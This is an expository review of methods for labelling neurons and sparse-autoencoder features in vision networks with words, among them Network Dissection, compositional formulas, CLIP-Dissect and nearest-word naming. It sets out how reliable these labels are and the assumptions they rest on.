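# Language-based labelling of neurons and visual features: reliability, assumptions and limits

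## What a text label on a neuron claims

Neuron labelling means describing in words what one part of a neural network responds to. A vision network takes an image as a grid of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers, each computing many numbers from those in the layer before. Training adjusts the connections between layers until the outputs are right often enough, but engineers don't assign a role to any particular part. Researchers who want to know what the network has learned therefore look for a part whose numbers rise when something recognisable, such as a dog or a patch of snow, is in the picture, and name the part after it. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) identifies Network Dissection, a method from 2017, as perhaps the first to automate this naming for vision networks. Many other methods have followed.

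### Units, activations and a running example

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied Network Dissection to a version of VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as runways and ski resorts. VGG-16 is an image network with 13 convolutional layers followed by three further layers. The last convolutional layer has 512 channels. Each channel applies one learned filter at every position in the image, producing a coarse map of numbers. Researchers usually reduce this map to one number per image by taking its average or its peak. The choice matters because a small airplane in the corner of a photograph can give a high peak but a low average.

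*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as anything in the network that returns a single number, its activation, for each input. Neurons, channels and directions all qualify. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a direction as a linear combination of the neurons in a layer. For example, the activation of a direction could be 0.8 times one neuron's activation plus 0.6 times another's.

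A label is a word, phrase or longer description meant to describe what a unit responds to. *LINE* (2026) formalises labelling as a function that takes a unit and returns text. To find or test a label, researchers run a collection of images, the probing set, through the network and record the unit's activation on each one. They compare these activations with a concept vector, which lists whether, or how strongly, a given concept is present in each image. Its entries can come from human raters, an annotated dataset or another model. The label is better the more closely the two lists agree, but methods of scoring the agreement differ considerably.

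Bau and colleagues compared the regions where each VGG-16 unit was most active with the regions that a separate segmentation model had marked for each of 1,825 concepts. The best match for unit 150 was "airplane", which was not a label in the network's training data. Those labels were scene names like "airfield" and "hangar". The researchers then tested the unit on ImageNet, a collection of object photographs that the network had not trained on. A threshold on the unit's peak activation distinguished airliners and warplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

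### Where the words and the units come from

CLIP is a model trained on images with captions. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents that input (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025, *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*). Training makes the embeddings of an image and its caption point in similar directions within a shared space. To classify a picture, one embeds a sentence such as "A photo of a tabby cat" for each candidate class and picks the class whose sentence embedding is closest to the picture's. With a list of candidate labels in place of the classes, the same method can fill in a concept vector without human raters. However, writing the word "tiger" across a photograph can be enough to make CLIP classify it as a tiger.

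A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and answers in text. In LLaVA, a widely used example, CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into a set of embeddings, and an adapter converts these into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model then writes its answer from the converted image and the user's prompt. A VLM can therefore write its own description instead of having to choose one from a list, as a CLIP-based method does.

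A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. It rewrites the layer's activations v as a longer list z with few non-zero entries, then rebuilds v from z:

z = σ(E(v − b)),  v̂ = Dz + b

Here E and D are learned matrices, b is a learned offset, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Training minimises ‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity in z, and λ sets the balance. Each entry of z is a feature, which makes it a unit with its own activation, and the matching column of D is its direction in the original layer. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on a layer of CLIP's image encoder with 65,536 features, 64 times the number of dimensions in the layer. The SAE's training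 uses no text, so each feature still needs a label afterwards.

The designers of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) choose a list of concepts before training, train one unit to score each concept, and base the final classification on those scores alone. As Kulkarni and colleagues note, this guarantees coverage of the chosen concepts but rules out discovering unlisted ones. CBMs are also useful for testing labelling methods, because the intended label of each concept unit is known in advance.

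### The claim itself

The layers up to and including a unit compute a function from an image x to an activation f(x). Oikarinen and colleagues describe the unit's label as a human-readable approximation of that function. Someone who labels unit 150 "airplane" therefore predicts that its activation will be high for every image that contains an airplane and low for every other image, including images outside the probing set.

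*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treats a label, in its yes-or-no form, as the claim that a unit activates on all and only the inputs the description covers. The paper studies language models, but this definition applies directly to vision models. A label can be too broad or too narrow. "Animals" is too broad for a unit that responds only to dogs, because it wrongly predicts that the unit will activate on horses. "Black cat" is too narrow for a unit that responds to every cat, since the unit also activates on tabbies. A label that avoids both errors is faithful, though its wording may still be ambiguous. "Airplane", for example, leaves open whether a cockpit interior or a paper dart counts, and Huang and colleagues remark that explanations often need explanations of their own.

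The location of a feature's activity can also be misleading, because vision transformers, the design behind many CLIP image encoders, mix information across all patches of an image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced SAE activations back to the patches that caused them and often found that these were not the patches where activation was highest. One feature that seemed to respond to an open mouth also needed eyes and a nose.

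### Claims that need separate evidence

"This unit responds to snow" is an input-side claim, because it describes what activates the unit. People easily infer from it that "the network uses this unit to recognise snowy places", which is an output-side claim. Oikarinen and colleagues express the output-side claim as a different function, which describes how the network's output changes with z when the unit's activation is set to z and the rest of the layer is held fixed. An input-side label can be perfect even if the later layers do not use the unit.

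In the running example, the two sides agree rather well. Bau and colleagues set units' outputs to zero, one at a time, to find which units mattered most for recognising ski resorts. The top four detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. With all four removed, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. With the top 20 removed, it fell to 53.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy over all 365 scene types barely changed (53.3% to 52.6%).

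SAE features give a less tidy picture. Kulkarni and colleagues gave each of their 65,536 features an interpretability score, for how well its best label fitted its activations, and a steerability score. For the latter they fed LLaVA a blank white image, forced the feature to a fixed value, asked for a one-word description, and compared the answer with the label. They split both scores at the average:

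| | Weak steering | Strong steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label fits poorly | 36.26% | 25.03% |
| Label fits well | 19.87% | 18.84% |

These figures imply that 49% of the features with well-fitting labels steered strongly, compared with 41% of the others. The link is weak. One might expect a stronger one, because the steering score also uses the label, so a wrong label should lower both scores.

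Joseph and colleagues looked for features that shift CLIP's answers towards a few words when forced on, and found that typically only 10–15% of features in the deeper layers do. They note that some of the others may work only in combination, or may represent something missing from their word list. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that blurring the image regions picked out by SAE features weakened an aircraft classifier's evidence more than blurring random regions did, but suppressing the features themselves changed none of its final predictions. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) likewise reports that, in language models, features whose labels match the inputs that activate them are relatively poor at steering the output.

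Saying that unit 150 in VGG-16 detects airplanes does not imply that it is the only unit that does. More than one unit in the same layer matches "airplane", and more than one matches "head". Removing unit 150 may therefore leave the network's handling of airplanes largely intact.

A unit's label may not be faithful even if people find its top images coherent, because they are judging only a handful of images and people are good at finding a theme. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study of the language model BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which the top examples for random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as those for real neurons.

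### Units with several meanings

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things and monosemantic if it responds to one. In the standard vision example, from Olah and colleagues, neuron 4e:55 of the network InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Olah and colleagues rejected the explanation that cats and cars share some subtle shape, because images optimised to excite the neuron showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as distinct things. A label that names only one of these is too narrow, so some methods allow compound labels. *Beyond Top Activations* gives the example of a weighted sum, "3 × dog + 2 × cat".

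"Disentangled" describes a whole set of units, in which different units carry different concepts. One clean airplane detector is no evidence of that, since the other 511 channels might mix concepts. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, make a similar distinction between having one concept per unit, which we can check one unit at a time, and having one unit per concept, which requires comparing units.

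The usual explanation of polysemantic units is superposition, meaning that the network represents more concepts than the layer has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, assume that each concept i has a direction Wᵢ and adds xᵢWᵢ to the layer's activations when it is present with strength xᵢ. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number grows exponentially with n if the angles need only be close to right angles. Because such directions overlap slightly, reading off one concept picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. If each concept is rare, two seldom occur together and interference stays low.

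For example, two neurons can represent three concepts as directions of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart. If only the first concept is present, with strength t, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting negative readings to zero, as many networks do at each layer, gives the correct strengths of t, 0 and 0. If all three concepts are present equally, they cancel and the layer looks as it would for an empty image. With three concepts and only two neurons, at least one neuron must take part in representing more than one concept, so anyone labelling neurons one by one will find it polysemantic.

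On this account, the remedy is to label better-chosen directions, and some evidence suggests that this works in vision. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) describes a neuron that responded to apples, sports and net-like patterns, and two nearby directions that each responded to one kind of image. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs split up some polysemantic neurons and found curve detectors that earlier neuron-by-neuron study had missed.

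None of this proves superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats it as a hypothesis and points out that methods like SAEs can recover interpretable features even without superposition. Shi and colleagues give a simple alternative explanation for why a neuron might respond to several concepts. If two concepts are stored along two neurons and both directions are then rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both concepts, although the directions are still at right angles and there are no more concepts than neurons. According to their survey, nobody has measured how much each mechanism contributes in a real trained network.

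### What a label takes for granted

A label depends on the following assumptions, though not every method needs all of them. Network Dissection, for example, does not use text embeddings.

- The vocabulary contains the right concept, since a method that picks from a list will return its best entry even if every entry is wrong.
- The probing images are varied enough to tell the label from its rivals, which they are not if every airplane in them stands on a runway.
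- Image embeddings and text embeddings are comparable, so that closeness between the two reflects shared meaning.
- The strongest activations represent the rest, even though, as *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) points out, the images behind them often share broad attributes that lead to under-specified labels.
- The judge of whether a concept is present, be it a person, a segmentation model or CLIP, is right.
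- The unit has one meaning.
- Words can express that meaning, which is harder for units like the high-low frequency detectors in *Zoom In*, active where fine detail on one side meets smooth blur on the other.

### Why errors matter

People act on labels. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) use descriptions of units to audit models. For example, they check whether a melanoma classifier relies on the signs in the ABCDE diagnostic rule or on spurious features. If a unit that responds to rulers in the photograph were labelled "irregular border", an auditor would wrongly accept it.

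Missing labels also make a model harder to audit. Kulkarni and colleagues trained their SAE on ImageNet, yet between 27% and 45% of the concepts in two ImageNet-related lists matched none of its features. An auditor who searches for one of those concepts and finds nothing cannot tell whether the model lacks the concept or the labelling missed it.

An inaccurate label matters more when someone uses it to edit the model. Joseph and colleagues suppressed SAE features for blondeness to improve CLIP's gender classification of celebrity photographs, and features for written text to defend it against the tiger trick. Both edits helped. But if a label is too narrow, suppressing the feature also removes whatever else it responds to, and the person making the edit has no warning.

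## Labels found by matching activations to listed concepts

In the oldest automatic labelling methods, researchers list the candidate concepts in advance and label each unit with the concept whose vector best matches the unit's activations.

### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) took their concept vectors from human annotation. They merged five image collections into one, called Broden, in which most objects, parts and materials are outlined to the pixel. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Broden gave them 1,197 concepts to test against each unit.

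Labelling one channel of a convolutional layer then takes five steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the channel's activation map.
2. Find the threshold T that only 0.5% of the channel's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotations by interpolating between its values, and mark the pixels that reach T. The marked pixels form the unit's mask, M.
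4. For each concept c, compare the mask with the annotated region L by intersection over union, IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|. The sums run over all images with annotations of the concept's type, such as textures or parts.
5. Label the unit with the highest-scoring concept, provided its IoU exceeds 0.04.

IoU runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical regions), so a cut-off of 0.04 is low. If the mask and the concept cover equal areas, an IoU of 0.04 means that about 8% of each overlaps the other. Step 2 partly explains such low scores because it fixes the mask at roughly 0.5% of all pixels. A concept that covers 10% of them, as sky might, cannot score above 0.05 even if the unit never activates on anything else. A low IoU can therefore result from a poor match or from a concept that covers a large area.

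Bau and colleagues mainly wanted to rank networks by how many distinct concepts their units detect, and the ranking stayed the same when they changed the cut-off. The cut-off matters more to someone who wants to trust a single label.

They also asked raters to look at 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and judge whether the label described most of them. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by humans. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only units that people had been able to interpret. They attribute the weak result in the first layer to Broden's vocabulary, which has too few words for simple colours and textures. In a middle layer, the method assigned the label "crosswalk" to a unit that a person had described as "horizontal lines".

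### One label for two meanings

Suppose the probing images contain exactly 50 patches showing cats and 50 showing cars, all the same size. A unit fires on all 100 patches and on nothing else.

| Candidate label | Patches in both mask and concept | Patches in either | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 50 | 100 | 0.5 |
| car | 50 | 100 | 0.5 |
| cat OR car | 100 | 100 | 1 |

Network Dissection has no entry for "cat OR car", so it labels a unit that responds to both as either "cat" or "car", depending on how the program breaks the tie. Either label scores more than twelve times the cut-off but omits half of what the unit responds to. Someone who reads "cat" will wrongly predict that the unit does not respond to cars.

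Readers could avoid this mistake if they saw the full ranking, where "car" is right next to "cat". Bau and colleagues note that a unit may pass the cut-off for several concepts, but they kept only the top one. Reporting the runners-up would help, though not always, because a unit that detects only cats may also score highly for related concepts such as "whisker" or "fur". Readers would have to work out which runners-up add information and which only repeat the top label.

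### Searching for formulas

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) let a neuron's label be a formula that joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many formulas to try them all, so they use beam search. The search scores each concept on its own by IoU and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these with one more concept in every permitted way, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length.

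They applied this to the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to classify scenes. Unit 483 received the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Unit 106 detects sports grounds in general, but Network Dissection gave it the single label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that included pitches, volleyball and tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places, but excluded football fields and railings, scored 0.17.

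Across all 512 units, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some of that rise was inevitable, because the longer formulas include the single concepts and the search keeps whatever scores best. Still, much of the units' behaviour remained unexplained. Mu and Andreas suggest noisy activations, errors in the units' responses, and concepts missing from Broden as possible reasons.

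An OR in a formula is also ambiguous, because the unit may have several meanings or one meaning for which the list has no word. Mu and Andreas had to look at the images to tell which was the case. They inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 31% fired for at least some unrelated things. Another 28 units (22%) had formulas that looked just as incoherent, but their images had something in common. One formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", all of which have vertical rails, a feature that Broden does not annotate.

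Beam search can also miss the best formula, because it discards low-scoring pairs of concepts that might have become the best option with a third concept added. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, devised a search that is certain to find the optimum. They found that 10–40% of beam-search formulas were suboptimal when concepts could overlap on the same pixels, as colours and objects do. Like earlier work, their search only covers formulas that use no concept twice and grow by one concept at a time, which excludes "(cat OR car) AND (red OR blue)" even if it would fit better.

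### CLIP-Dissect

Pixel annotation is expensive because annotators must outline each concept added to Broden in many images. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP instead of annotators. The method needs a network, any collection of images and any list of words or phrases.

CLIP first embeds all N images and M words. The inner product of image i's embedding with word m's embedding gives the entry Pᵢₘ of an N × M matrix P, so each column of P is a concept vector. The network under study then processes the same images, and the program records a list of N activations for each unit, one per image, each averaged over the activation map. A similarity function compares the unit's list with every column of P, and the highest-scoring word becomes the label.

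The choice of similarity function has a large effect on how often the labels are correct. Oikarinen and Weng tested several functions on the output units of ResNet-50, a network that sorts images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The correct label for each output unit is the name of its class. With the class names as the word list and ImageNet's validation images as the probing set, cosine similarity found the correct name for 15.9% of units. Their own function, soft WPMI (weighted pointwise mutual information), found it for 95.0%. They suspect that cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit.

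Soft WPMI first turns each row of P into probabilities, p(m|xᵢ), which state how likely CLIP considers word m for image xᵢ compared with the other words on the list. The score of word m for a unit is then

score(m) = Σᵢ log[1 + wᵢ(p(m|xᵢ) − 1)] − λ log p(m)

The weight wᵢ is the probability that image i is a true example of what the unit detects. It falls linearly from 0.998 for the image with the highest activation to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all others. An image with weight 0 contributes log 1 = 0, so only the top 100 images affect the sum. If their weights were exactly 1, the sum would be the logarithm of the probability that every one of those images shows m, and a single image with probability 0 would rule the word out. With a weight of 0.998, such an image multiplies the probability by 0.002 instead of 0, so the word can still score highest if it fits the other images well.

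The second term penalizes words such as "photo" that would score well on almost any unit's top images. Here p(m) is the same product averaged over all units in the layer, and λ is 1 in the main experiments. A unit's label therefore depends partly on the other units in its layer.

CLIP-Dissect needs no labelled images, and its vocabulary can be changed by editing a text file. It labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, compared with more than four hours for Network Dissection and more than 14 for compositional explanations. Oikarinen and Weng also compared CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection on 267 output units of a scene classifier whose class names are in Broden. CLIP-Dissect gave the exact class name for 58% of these units and Network Dissection for 44%, even though only Network Dissection used Broden's annotations.

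The paper acknowledges three limits. Averaging the activation map discards information about where in the image the unit was active. The method also depends on CLIP representing the subject well, which it may not do for something like astronomical images. Finally, one word is often too simple for a unit that has a complicated function or responds to different things at different activation levels. A one-word label would again describe only half of the cat-or-car unit's behaviour.

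Losing location information affects the labels of units in early layers. CLIP scores whole images, so it cannot separate a pattern from the objects that usually have it. One unit that probably detects stripes received the label "zebra", and another that seems to respond to blue received "underwater". A third unit activated on white backgrounds, but the method missed this completely.

Using only 100 images can also produce labels that fit lower-ranked images poorly. When Oikarinen and Weng sampled images from further down the ranking, labels tended to fit the top 0.1% quite well, but many images in the top 1% and 5% were only loosely related to the label. In a set of 100,000 images, the top 0.1% is the 100 images that soft WPMI uses.

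Label quality also depends on the version of CLIP and the wording of the concepts. Dreyer and colleagues compared three versions of CLIP inside the method and found that CLIP-LAION consistently gave worse labels than the other two. Embedding "a photograph of a dog" instead of "dog" improved the labels with all three.

### When no listed word fits

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, show that a search can return a formula even when nothing on the list fits. They divided each unit's activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and searched for a formula for each range. In the weakest range, the search often found no real alignment and returned the same formulas for many units. These contained "building" when the concept masks came from human annotators and "person" when they came from a segmentation model.

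The opposite case, where the right word is certainly on the list, is rare outside tests. Oikarinen and Weng measured how close CLIP-Dissect's labels came to the true class names of ResNet-50's output units, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The probing images were the same each time:

| Word list | Similarity to the true name |
| --- | --- |
| Broden's concepts | 0.42 |
| 3,000 common English words | 0.42 |
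| 20,000 common English words | 0.53 |
| ImageNet's class names | 0.97 |

Most of the error came from the vocabulary rather than the matching. Hidden units have no official names, so the last row has no equivalent for them.

The usual safeguard against bad labels is to discard those with low scores. Oikarinen and Weng chose their cut-off using human judgements of 500 units. A label earned 1 point if it fitted most of the unit's ten top images, 0.5 if it fitted about half, and 0 otherwise. They set the cut-off at 0.16, the lowest soft WPMI score above which labels averaged 0.75 points. By this standard, 70% of the units in one network and 78% in another counted as interpretable. Labels below the cut-off still averaged 0.53 points, so it separates good labels from bad ones only roughly.

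In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) argue that a fixed cut-off does not transfer between word lists or probing sets, because the scores depend on both. They labelled four vision transformers with CLIP-Dissect, using 20,000 common words and 113,305 images, and kept only units that scored above the average for their layer. On average, between 309 and 331 of the 768 units in a layer (40–43%) remained. In the last layer of ResNet-50, 893 of 2,048 units remained. The remaining labels used only 1,450 of the 20,000 words, and "green" was the label for 19 units in the first layer of one model.

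These counts do not show how many units have a fitting label. A cut-off at the average score keeps something like 40–50% of the units in most layers, and it could do so even in a layer where every label was wrong. Dorszewski and colleagues chose it so that they could compare the kinds of concept in different layers using similar numbers of units. They acknowledge that it hides differences in how interpretable layers and models are. DINOv2 had clearly higher scores than most of the other models, and a fixed cut-off would have kept more of its units.

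*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) introduces INVERT, a method that uses a statistical test to check whether a unit's activations on images of a concept differ from those on other images by more than chance. For one unit in a vision transformer, a deliberately poor label failed the test (p = 0.35), while all of INVERT's own labels passed (p < 0.005). The test is useful for rejecting labels with no connection to the unit. But with tens of thousands of images, even a weak association will be statistically significant, so "animal" could easily pass for a unit that responds only to dogs.

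None of these filters can find a word that is missing from the list, so someone has to look at the images and suggest one. La Rosa and Gilpin built this into their method by replacing human annotation with a segmentation model that can outline any concept a user types in. One unit had received a formula made up of "trade name", "brand name" and similar terms, with an IoU of 0.093. Its images looked more like shop fronts, and the IoU rose after the researchers added words for shops and shop windows to the list. The user changes only the list, not the label, so a suggested word does not enter the label if it matches the activations less well than the existing words.

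Using a segmentation model to annotate images is convenient, but it makes the labels depend on that model as well. On a dataset that also had human annotations, formulas from the two sources shared 86% of their concepts in the weakest activation range but only 56% in the strongest, the range people usually care about. Many of the disagreements were harmless, such as "CD player" against "video player". In others, neither list had a word for the pattern that the images shared, and the two searches returned different substitutes.

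### When the probing images change

A unit can appear to mean different things on different data. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran sentences from four text collections through BERT, a language model, and looked at the ten that activated each neuron most. For neuron 221, the top Quora questions suggested that it detected the meanings of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences suggested historical events or sentences that begin with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across the four collections, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Their argument also applies to other methods that interpret a unit from its top examples.

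They attribute this to the geometry of BERT's embedding space. Each collection occupies its own region, and neighbouring sentences within a region tend to resemble each other. The sentences furthest along any direction will be neighbours, so they will have something in common, but what they share depends on the region. This also explains why random directions looked as coherent as neurons. Annotators agreed on a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions and 80% of those for neurons, but in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. Vision networks may be less prone to this, since Bau and colleagues found that randomly rotating a layer sharply reduced the number of listed concepts its units matched.

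In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied Network Dissection twice to the same scene classifier, once with images from ADE20k and once with images from Pascal, both of which are parts of Broden. Of 123 units, 60 received very different labels. Unit 239 was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal, and unit 384 was labelled "washer" with one and "bicycle" with the other. Unit 435 changed from "runway" to "airplane", an expected confusion if the two usually appear together.

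Such units might be polysemantic, with each collection revealing one of their meanings. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the label from one collection usually scored below 0.04 on the other. These low scores are only limited evidence against this, because IoU is also low for rare concepts. The unit's mask covers about 0.5% of pixels, so a concept that covers less than 0.02% cannot reach 0.04 even if the unit activates on every instance of it. Concept frequencies differ a lot between the collections. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

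Changing the collection also changed the list of available words, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the images. A second experiment in the same paper isolates it better. For each of 32 concepts that occur in both collections, the researchers used each collection to learn a direction in the network that separates images with the concept from images without it. The directions worked well on their own collections, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

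CLIP-Dissect's word list does not have to be tied to its probing images, but its results still depend on those images. When Oikarinen and Weng used the 1,000 class names as the word list, the method correctly named 95.0% of ResNet-50's output units with ImageNet as the probing images, 70.5% with Broden, and 46.2% with CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures. CIFAR-100 has no images of dogs or birds, yet the method still, surprisingly, named the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. It identified a heron unit from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Presumably CLIP picks up the same faint resemblance as the unit does, but a person looking at those pictures could not have confirmed the label.

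A label can score highly even when the probing images have little to do with the network's task. La Rosa and Gilpin probed a network trained to tell bird species apart with ADE20k, which mostly shows rooms and streets. The best-matching concepts for the strongest activations included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.33, and "car", with 0.22, both far above Network Dissection's cut-off. The labels may well be accurate for those images, but they give no information about how the network recognises birds.

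Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend probing with images similar to those the network was trained on. Oikarinen and colleagues instead conclude from the BERT study that researchers should choose the probing set carefully or confirm labels on several sets. Familiar images are the right choice for learning what a unit does in normal use, but unfamiliar ones are needed to test a label said to hold for all images or to audit how the network will behave on unfamiliar inputs. The probing set also limits which units can be labelled at all. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) notes that, for language models, the choice of text determines which SAE features researchers can score.

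Labels can change even when the source of the images stays the same. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat labelling as machine learning in reverse, a search for the concept that fits a given unit. This lets them borrow a standard result about sampling error. If a list has |C| concepts and the researcher scores each image as a whole, then with probability 1 − δ every measured IoU is within

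√( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2m )

of its true value, where m is the number of images that activate the unit or contain the concept. For 1,000 concepts and 95% confidence, the possible error is 0.23 when m is 100 and 0.023 when m is 10,000. This is a worst case, and typical errors will be smaller. But it shows why labels for rare concepts are fragile: m stays small for them even in a large collection.

Yan and colleagues then measured the instability. They drew 100 new probing sets from the original by picking images at random with replacement, a procedure known as bootstrapping, and labelled every unit on each set. The table gives the share of runs in which a unit received its most common label:

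| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Network Dissection | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |

All the resampled sets come from the same collection, so these figures don't capture the larger changes that Ramaswamy and colleagues saw. Some of the variation will be between near-synonyms, which matters little, but neither method is consistently more stable, and Network Dissection ranges from very stable to erratic depending on the network.

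Their remedy is to report a set of labels instead of one, adding the most frequent labels first until the set accounts for, say, 95 of the 100 runs. They prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right concept, if that concept is on the list and its true score exceeds every other by a fixed margin. The bound doesn't apply to the cat-or-car unit, because "cat" and "car" tie. In practice the method would still handle this unit well, since some resampled sets would contain more cats and others more cars, and both words would end up in the set of labels. But if the unit fired on 90 cats and 10 cars, "cat" would win practically every run, and the label would again omit cars.

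## Labels found by comparing directions with text embeddings

The methods in the previous section label a unit from its activations on many images. Other methods use the unit's direction and need no concept vectors. If the direction lies in a space that also contains text embeddings, such as CLIP's, a program can compare it with the embedding of every word on a list and use the closest word as the label.

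"Closest" means highest cosine similarity, which for two vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors depends only on the angle between them, not on their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

### Naming features by the nearest word

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, reversed the usual order of building a CBM, in which the concepts come first. Their system, DN-CBM, learns features with an SAE, names them, and only then trains a classifier on them. The naming works as follows:

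1. Train an SAE on the embeddings that CLIP's image encoder gives for a large collection of web images.
2. Embed 20,000 common English words with CLIP's text encoder.
3. Take each feature's direction, which is its column of the decoder matrix D, and assign the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with it.

Each column of D is what this SAE outputs when only the corresponding feature is active. If the feature stands for fog, the output should resemble the embedding of a picture that contains only fog. CLIP's training should have placed such a picture near the caption "fog". Rao and colleagues still call it surprising that the columns match words so well.

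The features with the highest similarities received names such as "turquoise", "striped", "sunglasses" and "asleep". Their top images fitted these names in four datasets, and the "asleep" feature picked out sleeping animals of several species. To check less favourable cases, Rao and colleagues sampled features with high, intermediate and low similarity to their assigned word. They asked people whether each feature's top images had a common theme and, if so, whether the name fitted it. The themes became less clear and the names fitted less well as similarity fell.

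A low similarity is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether the list has no word for the feature's meaning or the feature has no clear meaning. Rao and colleagues suggest a larger vocabulary, which would help only in the first case.

### How the nearest word goes wrong

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, used a similar method on individual image patches instead of whole images. Their SAE has 8,192 features in six nested groups. Training requires the first group to rebuild the embedding as well as it can by itself, then the first two groups together, and so on. As a result, the early features represent general concepts and the later ones add detail.

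The nearest-word rule fails for the later features because their directions represent only what the earlier ones left out. One feature responds to baked potatoes, but the general potato feature is active on the same patches and already accounts for most of the embedding. The baked-potato direction therefore represents roughly the difference between a baked potato and potatoes in general, and the word nearest to it was "Inspiron", a line of laptops.

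To fix this, the researchers add the general features back before looking for a name. They count feature a as a parent of another feature if a is active on at least 75% of the patches where the other is active, weighted by activation strength. They then compare the words with

u = b + 1.33 (w d + Σₐ cₐ wₐ dₐ)

Here d is the feature's direction, dₐ is the direction of parent a, and cₐ is the co-occurrence share just described. The weights w and wₐ are average activations on the 30 patches that activate the feature most, and b is the SAE's learned offset. The researchers chose the factor 1.33 by trial and error. With its parents' directions added, the baked-potato feature gets a sensible name.

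The name now describes a typical patch on which the feature is active, which isn't quite the same as describing the feature. Suppressing the feature removes only d and leaves the parents' contribution to the embedding, so a label found from u is better suited to predicting when the feature activates than what an edit will do.

Wittenmayer and colleagues also enlarged the vocabulary with multi-word expressions and phrases from web captions. They embedded each entry in sentence templates for nouns, verbs and adjectives, because the usual "a photo of a ..." template favours nouns. They still found several kinds of naming failure:

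- Near-misses, such as "accessory fruit" and "baking dish", are related to what the feature responds to but inaccurate.
- Some names reflect spurious correlations.
- A shape or texture with no common name gets the name of an object with a similar shape, such as "pigs knuckles".
- The right word may be missing from the vocabulary.

In one group of features under "sun lounger", the images made sense but the names of several specific features were too general. The researchers suspect that the vocabulary lacked the right words or that CLIP's two encoders represent such fine distinctions differently. Adding the parents may also contribute, since it pulls each specific feature towards its parent's name.

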